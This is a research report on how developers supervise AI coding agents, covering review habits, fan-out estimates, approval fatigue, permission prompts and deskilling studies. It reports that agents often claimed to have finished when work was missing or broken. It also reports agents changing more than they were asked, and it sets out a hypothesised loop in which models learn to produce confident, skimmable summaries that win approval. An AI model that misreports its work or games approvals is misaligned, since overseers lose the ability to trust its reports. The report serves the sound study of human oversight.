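The interviewed developers rarely monitored agents in real time and instead looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is because the tasks were small and soon finished. Watching may also have had little benefit, since some developers found that once an agent had gone off course, correcting it didn't help. One developer would stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

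The developers discussed review more than any other kind of supervision work, and how much they reviewed depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" when building a demo. Reviewing an agent's code took longer than reviewing one's own, and each correction required another full review because the agent might have changed something else while making it.

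To cope with the volume, developers used shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries of the changes, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. With most of these shortcuts, developers relied on something shorter that the agent had helped to produce instead of reading the code. If the agent misunderstood the task, its summary and tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

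The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they describe work with much weaker agents than today's. The researchers also asked people what they did before, during and after the agent's work, which partly explains why the answers fall into those three stages.

### How common each practice is

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers in August and September 2026. They kept 203 responses after discarding nearly two-thirds of submissions as incomplete, duplicated, rushed or otherwise unreliable. Half of the respondents used agents daily.

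| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Require approval or a warning before risky actions | 63% |
| Compare the agent's code with the requirements | 63% |
| Watch the agent's output and intervene when needed | 57% |
| Inspect the changes to the code | 56% |
| Restrict what the agent can access | 53% |
| Require extra human review for high-risk changes | 50% |
| Rely on automated tests when reviewing | 38% |
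| Ask another developer to review | 21% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |
| Review with another AI tool | 12% |

The figure for watching is much higher than expected from the interviews. Agents changed a lot in the year between the two studies, and people who only glance occasionally may still say that they watch and intervene when needed. The figures are also self-reported. The low figure for logging is harder to dismiss. An agent can delete a file or send data to another service without leaving a trace in the finished code, so a developer who reviews only the code may never find out.

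Developers intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood what they wanted. In the survey, 65% said they stepped in because it had misread the task or was going in the wrong direction, 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51% because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason. Such commands may be rarer, but the answers suggest that supervising an agent involves re-explaining the goal more often than preventing damage.

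Wu and colleagues also asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work. About half gave agents a high level of autonomy for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), but only 34% did for planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 2.1% for the kind of work. A developer's general habits are therefore a better guide to how closely they supervise than the type of work, although neither explains most of the variation.

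### What supervision costs

Agents made work lighter for most respondents: 83% said that agents reduced their workload, and 72% that tasks took less mental effort. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and this much demanding supervision. The two are compatible, because agents take over a lot of the routine work and leave people to check things they did not write. The activities most often rated as very or extremely demanding were:

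- understanding and reviewing unfamiliar code (59%)
- tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58%)
- dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

Agents add to this work when their reports are wrong. In the survey, 41% said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. More than two-thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other things were somewhat more likely to report approving such code (a correlation of about 0.24). A survey taken at one time cannot show whether the strain leads people to approve it. Approving a lot of it might also make monitoring harder.

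Supervising an agent sometimes takes so much effort that people don't delegate at all. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be quicker or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. Similarly, Sheridan and Hennessy noted in 1984 that operators who did not trust an automatic system might spend a lot of time checking it, and beyond some point would be more efficient doing the job themselves.

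Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy. In 175 usable answers, 66% asked for agents that do the work more reliably. The other answers were about control:

- 35% wanted agents to be observable, so that users can see what they are doing and why.
- 34% wanted agents to be bounded by permissions and other limits.
- 19% wanted their actions to be reversible.

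An answer could mention several of these, and 59% mentioned at least one form of control. The survey also asked for the one thing people would fix or add. Among the 90 people who answered both questions, about the same share mentioned reliability each time. Limits came up in 32% of answers about autonomy but only 12% of answers about general improvements, and observability in 28% and 14%. The second question allowed only one improvement, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, people seem to want reliable agents in any case, and to think about limits and observability especially when they imagine watching agents less.

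### Supervising several agents at once

A developer who is waiting for one agent can start another. Johnston and colleagues measured how often Codex users did this in the week before 11 June 2026, counting two agents as simultaneous if their turns overlapped for more than 30 seconds. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once (63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organisational users), and most of the others ran at most two. Among OpenAI's own workers, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

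These figures are peaks, so someone who ran five agents for one minute counts the same as someone who ran five all week. They also don't measure how well anyone supervised the agents.

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and how much attention it needs before it can work alone again. With agents in place of robots, the estimate is:

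agents per person = (time an agent can be left alone ÷ time it needs from the user) + 1

An agent that can work alone for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention takes up five of every 50 minutes of the user's time. The user can therefore manage ten such agents, attending to one while the other nine work. If agents can work alone for only 15 minutes, each takes up five of every 20 minutes, and the user can manage four.

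This is a best case, and several things make the real number lower.

**Longer runs can need longer reviews.** An agent that works alone for 45 minutes usually produces more than one that works for 15. If the longer run needs 15 minutes of attention instead of five, the user can still manage only four agents (45 ÷ 15 + 1), even though each works alone for three times as long. Olsen and Goodrich make a similar point about a robot that can work alone for a long time but takes instructions only in formal logic. Writing the instructions could take more time than the robot saves.

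**Switching takes time.** Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide the time a robot needs from its user into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem, and giving it a command. They expect the first two to take longer as a person takes on more robots. If switching adds three minutes to each five-minute visit, the estimated number of agents one person can supervise drops from ten to six when each agent works alone for 45 minutes.

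**Agents have to queue.** A user with ten agents on this schedule has no free time. If one review takes 15 minutes instead of five, each of the other nine agents waits an extra ten minutes, which adds up to 90 minutes of lost work. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed much worse when busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the user could supervise seven agents instead of ten, or two instead of four.

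**Users notice problems late.** The formula uses the time an agent can work before it needs help, which may be much shorter than the time it keeps running. An agent that runs for 45 minutes but misreads the task after ten can be left alone for only ten minutes. The user can therefore manage three agents, not the ten they would get by using the full 45 minutes. If the user finds the error at the end, they may also have to undo 35 minutes of work.

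Cummings and Mitchell revised the formula for estimating how many agents one person can supervise. Along with the attention an agent needs, they counted the time it waits in a queue or waits for the person to notice a problem. They tested this in a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Counting the waiting time reduced the estimated number of drones per person by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not notice when a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated system that was supposed to need little intervention, the estimate fell by 36%.

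These percentages probably don't carry over to coding agents. A drone waiting for instructions may miss its target, while a coding agent that stops usually loses only time and can notify the user that it has stopped. The drone results are more relevant to an agent that keeps working after a mistake, because it may give no sign that anything is wrong.

The number of agents a user can supervise also depends on how much the user trusts them. Olsen and Wood first measured how long robots could run by themselves, but found that people consistently left them alone for less time than that. Users saw trouble coming and stepped in early, or gave the robots short tasks because they didn't trust them with longer ones. If an agent can work alone for 45 minutes but its user checks it every 15, the user can manage about as many agents as if each needed help every 15 minutes.

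Sometimes the work itself limits how many agents are useful. Olsen and Goodrich point out that sending several robots to the same target achieves nothing, and that robots in a crowded space get in each other's way. Two coding agents can have similar problems if they edit the same file. The formula is still useful for rough planning, provided users treat its answer as a maximum and count everything that takes their attention, including planning and review.

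### Agents that review other agents

Users can supervise more agents by having other agents do some of the supervising. In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues studied, developers delegated review more often than any other stage. Some used a model from a different company to review the work because they expected it to have different blind spots. Others ran a separate review for each kind of problem, such as security, missing tests or unnecessary complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice. Some set up a loop in which one agent wrote code and another criticised it until there was nothing left to fix.

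Developers also used agents for monitoring. One had agents look for other agents that were stuck and help them. Another built a relay that passed messages between Claude and Codex, but stopped and alerted the developer if anything unusual happened. Some checks didn't need an agent. For example, a short program could run the relevant test after every edit and report a failure before the agent built on the mistake.

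These threads show what enthusiasts do, and Park and colleagues chose them because they described supervision in detail. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 12% of developers said they reviewed code with another AI tool.

How much a second agent helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss one error in five. If their misses are unrelated, only one error in 25 gets past both. If they miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Using models from different companies may make their mistakes less alike, but not independent, so agreement between two agents is weaker evidence than it looks.

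In the fan-out formula, a good reviewing agent reduces the time each working agent needs from the user. If it cuts a 15-minute review to five minutes, a user whose agents work alone for 45 minutes can manage ten of them instead of four. But the user also has to set up the reviewing agent, read its reports and deal with its false alarms. Someone must decide in advance what it should look for, what happens when it finds a problem, and when the cycle of criticism and correction should stop, because two agents could otherwise keep exchanging minor improvements long after the work is good enough.

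The user also has to judge whether the plan was right. In the library example, a reviewing agent that compared the code with the plan would have found nothing wrong, because the plan did not mention e-books. A reviewer that knew more about the library might have raised the question of whether members should get reminders about e-books, but the library would still have had to decide.

Understanding is also hard to delegate. Some developers in the threads read agents' code mainly to keep track of how their system worked, and one regularly rewrote a risky piece of the code by hand for the same reason. The developer who told Dhanorkar and colleagues about reading every line said that people deciding in meetings how to connect the code to other systems relied on this developer to know exactly how it worked. A second agent could explain the code, but the developer would still have to learn it before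 the meeting.

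## How does supervision change as users gain experience?

People who have used a coding agent for longer tend to give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, new users used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

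Anthropic thinks people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. A new user approves each action before the agent takes it, and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, and may also have better instincts about when to do so. Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off as users settle into a style. This may already be happening, but there is too little data on very experienced users to tell.

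### Are experienced users watching more closely?

The rise in interruptions suggests that people keep paying attention after they turn off the prompts, but it could have other causes.

The users who auto-approve may not be the ones who interrupt, because both figures are averages across all users with a given amount of experience. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40% of their turns and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of the rest. The overall interruption rate is then 9%, even though nobody is watching the auto-approved work. A separate interruption rate for auto-approved sessions would show whether users interrupt work they auto-approve.

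Users may also object to the agent's actions no more often than before, but by interrupting instead of refusing permission. Someone who gets a permission prompt for a bad command can refuse it, while someone on auto-approve has to interrupt. Longer turns also lead to more interruptions per turn, because they contain more actions that might need correcting. If every action has the same small chance of causing an interruption, and users interrupt 5% of ten-action turns, they will interrupt about 9% of 18-action turns.

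Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 14%, users had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

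The rise in auto-approve may partly come from people who had always wanted fewer prompts but took a while to change the default setting. People who rarely interrupted may also have been more likely to give up early, which would raise the average interruption rate without anyone becoming a better supervisor. The study includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published it on 18 February must have averaged about five a day.

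In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy more often approved actions without close review, which also gives some reason to doubt that more freedom comes with closer attention. Wu and colleagues cite another survey, by Choudhuri and colleagues, of 448 Microsoft developers. In it, people with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, as did people who were more tolerant of risk. Some of the apparent effect of experience may therefore be due to temperament.

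Anthropic is probably right about some users, because experienced users would not interrupt more if they had all stopped watching. But the data don't show how many users monitor the agent actively, or whether they interrupt at the right moments. The shift may also be slower outside software, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Even in Claude Code, newer users may develop differently. Anthropic has made auto mode the default on most plans, so many of them will never start by approving each action.

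### Three kinds of skill

Suppose an exams officer at a secondary school asks an agent to write a program that assigns pupils to exam rooms. Three kinds of skill would help the officer supervise it:

- **Familiarity with agents.** The officer asks for a plan before any code, and keeps the school's rules in a file that the agent reads every time.
- **Knowledge of the subject.** The officer knows that pupils with extra time need a separate room, and notices when the program puts them in the main hall.
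- **Judgement about when to look closely.** The officer checks the list of pupils with extra time name by name, but only glances at the room labels.

Familiarity with agents, knowledge of the task and careful checking don't always go together. A programmer who uses agents every day may know nothing about exam rules. An exams officer who knows all the rules may still, late on a Friday afternoon, approve a seating plan without reading it. The number of sessions someone has completed mainly measures their familiarity with agents.

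The best evidence on subject knowledge comes from Anthropic's June 2026 study, in which Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that particular task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

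| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Session abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Verified success means the user seemed to achieve their goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. Trouble means evidence of failure along the way, such as an error, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. An abandoned session is one that failed without producing any code.

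Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to help nearly as much as mastery. The figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separate users in software jobs from everyone else. A programming background made less difference than expertise in the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

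However, the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, and some of the same behaviour counts towards both. A user who tells the agent to run tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, the session is more likely to count as a verified success. A session that goes badly for other reasons may also make the user look less knowledgeable. The gap in partial success, which doesn't require firm evidence, suggests that testing doesn't explain the whole difference. A successful session can still contain errors; for example, the exams officer's program could pass every test and put one pupil in the wrong room.

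People who know the subject also hand over more work at a time. Each message from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Much of this gap comes from differences in the work and the users. After Anthropic controlled for those, each step up the five-point scale added about 9% more actions, which compounds to about 41% between novice and expert, compared with 140% before the controls. Longer turns can therefore reflect a user's skill at giving instructions as well as their trust in the agent.

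### Do people get better with practice?

Anthropic (2026) compared newer and longer-standing Claude users in *Learning curves*, an Economic Index report covering one week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about three points among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about four after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country.

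These controls make it less likely that longer-standing users succeed only because they choose easier tasks, but they cannot rule out that people who do badly leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed in 75% of their conversations and the other half in 55%, for an average of 65%. If 35 of the stronger users and 15 of the weaker ones remain after six months, the average rises to 69%, although nobody has improved. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start. To separate learning from these effects, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time, including those whose use declines.

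The report is also mainly about conversations with a chatbot, and Claude judged whether they had succeeded. Longer-standing users in the report were more likely to work through a task with Claude in several rounds, and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. In Claude Code, more experienced users used auto-approve more. These findings are compatible, because someone can turn off permission prompts and still revise the result many times, but they show that experience doesn't always lead people to delegate more. Experience with agents also has not predicted how well people catch defects.

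The evidence on how users judge when to look closely is much less direct. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that agents had written and developers had accepted. It found that core developers, who do most of a project's work, more often suggested alternative solutions and looked for ways to make the code easier to maintain. Peripheral developers, who contribute less, tended to accept changes even when the checks were incomplete. This difference may reflect better judgement, but core developers also know the project better and will have to work with the code for longer. The study also left out rejected changes, where some of the most careful reviewing may have happened.

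Acceptance rates are even harder to interpret. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents* describes Suproteem Sarkar's study of tens of thousands of users of the coding tool Cursor. Developers accepted the agent's edits about 6% more often, relative to the average, for each additional standard deviation of work experience. More experienced developers were also more likely to plan before asking for code. Schulz suggests that they may give better instructions, choose better-defined tasks, or feel more confident evaluating the code. That confidence may be justified, but it could also lead them to check too little.

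Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because people who let agents do more see more go wrong. Awareness itself probably doesn't make people careless.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

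People can also lose skills they already have, because an agent takes over much of the work that would keep them in practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge explained why this matters for supervision, writing mainly about industrial plants where operators monitored automatic control systems.

She argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable, so they automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they can't automate. The operator then has to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

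Taking over requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator can change the temperature of a process smoothly in a few steps, but one who has spent months watching a screen may overshoot and then not know whether the strange readings come from a fault or their own correction. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they are out of practice.

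Knowledge also fades without regular use, and people need to use it and see the results to develop it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned by running the process by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm may have to act long before they have that understanding.

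People are bad at monitoring, even though it looks easier than doing the task. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Having operators write the readings in a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the designers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good way to check each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

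Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators get so little practice in ordinary work.

Her argument about knowledge applies better to coding agents than her argument about quick reactions. A developer can usually take an hour to understand an agent's code before releasing it, and doesn't need the fine timing of someone controlling a chemical process. Developers are also more active than operators watching dials, because users still make most of the planning decisions. But they may have little idea how the code works after an agent has spent hours changing it. The problem of later generations may also be serious, because many people who supervise coding agents today learned to spot bad code by writing code themselves, and beginners may get much less of that practice.

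### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of an agent are trying to get their own work done while granting permissions, checking for errors and anticipating consequences. The agent produces more than they can read, so they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. They then get less practice in the critical thinking that supervision requires, so they rely on shortcuts even more.

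Mitchell and colleagues also describe how users' habits could affect the agents. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of good work and train their models to get more of them. If tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, the models will produce more of those, and careful review will become rarer still. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

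They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and the person has to keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds. They also expect agents to improve faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to think that adapting will be difficult, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt. Much of the evidence they cite comes from older automation, chatbots and users' own accounts of losing concentration. Direct evidence would have to show that the same people become worse at catching agents' mistakes after supervising agents for some time. The closest experiments so far are on people learning something new with AI.

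### Learning to code with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI stops programmers from learning the skills they would need to supervise it. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. None knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

After a ten-minute warm-up, the engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that had access to their code and could write the correct answer on request. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but Shen and Tamkin also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

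The group with AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the group without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, one of the skills supervisors need most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns, for which Anthropic gives these averages:

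| What the participant did | People | Quiz score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the code to the assistant | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
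| Relied on the assistant to check and fix code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own approach. People who ask about concepts may be better at learning anyway, so telling everyone to do the same might help less than the table suggests. The randomized comparison between the two main groups is much stronger evidence. It shows that AI help can make people learn less from a first attempt at something new, but it doesn't show that experienced developers forget what they already know.

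The participants also used an assistant that answered questions, which left them more to do than an agent would have. For *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited their code. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Nobody told the students they would later have to answer questions about their code.

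The students with the agent built a more accurate first version but understood it much less well. Everyone then had to extend their own game with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better on average, but only because they started with better code. They did worse after Balepur and colleagues accounted for the quality of the first version.

Students who knew less about web development produced first versions as good as everyone else's with the agent, but understood them less. An employer who looks only at the finished code may therefore be unable to tell which employees could supervise the next change. Students who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically also tended to understand less, though again they chose these habits themselves, so the habits may not be the cause.

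Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after the task, so the difference might have disappeared soon afterwards. A similar experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that the difference can last at least two days. Students with AI scored 89% on a coding task, and students without it scored 69%. On tests of what they remembered, the AI group scored 41% immediately and 39% after 48 hours, while the other group scored 53% and 52%.

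AI help can improve learning as well as reduce it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised later scores on tests without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations benefited most, while those who had the assistant write text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later performance without AI, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

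### Losing a skill that people already have

The best-known evidence that experts can lose skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can develop into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without this help after they had become used to it.

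*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises results for 19 doctors who had an average of 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they performed without AI, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

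The study was observational, so AI may not have caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences between the patients in the two periods, but others may remain. They also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

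*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the average number of adenomas per procedure nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first result is weak evidence against a loss of skill, because the average did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. That fall of about 20% is almost the same proportion as the fall in the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas, however, hardly changed.

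A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but showed no clear lasting gain or loss once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

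The two studies may both be right, because they tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

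Colonoscopy is only a rough guide to supervising agents. The doctor still performs the examination and looks at every image, whereas someone using an agent may do none of the work, so skills could fade faster with agents. On the other hand, a doctor has to notice a growth while the camera is moving, but a developer can reread code as often as they like. Both studies also measured how well doctors find growths without AI, not how well they notice the AI's mistakes.

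### Training and practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She wanted training to teach general ways of solving problems, because nobody can rehearse every possible fault. Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar measures for people who supervise agents, including regular work without AI, breaks, and rotation between tasks. They also suggest that users write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues based these proposals on earlier research and did not test them on people supervising agents.

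Most of the remedies researchers have tested concern learning with AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes several of these experiments. Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students AI help with mathematics. Unrestricted help improved the students' practice scores but lowered their scores when they later worked without AI, while a tutor designed to guide them through the problems largely avoided this harm. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose exercises with advice from an AI. They did better on their own immediately afterwards if the AI had compared its recommendation with an alternative than if it had explained only its own choice.

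Practice with AI may not be enough by itself to improve supervision. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also reports a study in which AI immediately improved people's accuracy, but their judgements before getting help did not clearly improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new items just after using AI fell over the weeks. Someone who supervises an agent every day could likewise become familiar with it without getting better at judging its work.

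Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether supervisors are still paying attention. An employer could also track how long people spend on each review. If reviews become shorter while reviewers approve just as much, the reviewers may have stopped reading carefully, or they may have become faster at it. Planted errors would help show which. But employers could also use such records to judge employees' performance, and people might then try to look careful instead of checking the work properly.

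Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Employers might avoid this problem by planting errors in separate exercises, much as pilots practise emergencies in a simulator. People would probably be less alert during real work than in an exercise, so the results would overstate how many errors they usually catch.

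Users may not choose to practise without agents. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they felt they understood their code less well. An employer who wants people to remain able to supervise agents may therefore have to set aside time for work without them and accept that some of that work will take longer.

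## Does approving each action keep the user in control?

A permission prompt lets the user veto one action at a time. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes Claude Code's Manual mode, in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or allow it and stop similar prompts. This nominally gives the user the final say on most actions that could do damage, but the prompt may not contain enough information for them to decide.

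Suppose the manager of a food bank asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from the list of donors. The agent writes a program and asks permission to run "python3 clean_donors.py". The prompt names the program without showing what it will do. The program might merge two entries for the same person, or delete everyone who shares a surname. To make an informed decision, the manager would have to read and understand the code.

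*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in real accidents. Of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command and not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some products request approval only for "this action", so users have to guess what they are approving. Claude Code's prompts show the command itself, which helps programmers but usually not other users.

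### How approval fatigue develops

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine actions, which users nearly always approve. Reading each prompt takes time and rarely reveals a problem, so after a while many people approve out of habit.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is an underestimate. One interviewee found careful reading exhausting. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent to work faster.

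People stay more attentive to some requests than to others. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is sensible if people can tell which requests need a closer look, but that can be difficult because a command that runs a program can delete files without containing the word "delete".

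Users can also avoid prompts by writing rules that allow some commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the last two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written rules, so the share of active users with nearly unlimited rules could be about 48% or about 24%.

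OpenAI found the same habit among users of Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users in the company's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". They argue that frequent approval prompts can make agents less safe, because frustrated users approve actions they don't understand, write rules that are too broad, or turn off the restrictions.

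A rule that a user sets to stop the prompts may not reflect what they want the agent to do. Salerno and colleagues warn product designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may have approved only out of tiredness. If the food bank's manager approves ten Python programs in a row and then chooses not to be asked again, the agent may run an eleventh that the manager would have refused.

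### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, but the rate alone is weak evidence of this.

Suppose 999 in every 1,000 actions are safe. A perfect reviewer would refuse only the dangerous one and approve 99.9%, just a tenth of a percentage point less than someone who approved everything without reading the prompts. A user who approves 97% refuses 30 actions in 1,000, but all 30 could be harmless actions they didn't want, and they could still approve the dangerous one.

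Codex's automated reviewer also approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Software doesn't get tired, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is fatigued. The rise in users' approval rate from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive or the agent may have proposed fewer actions that anyone would want to refuse.

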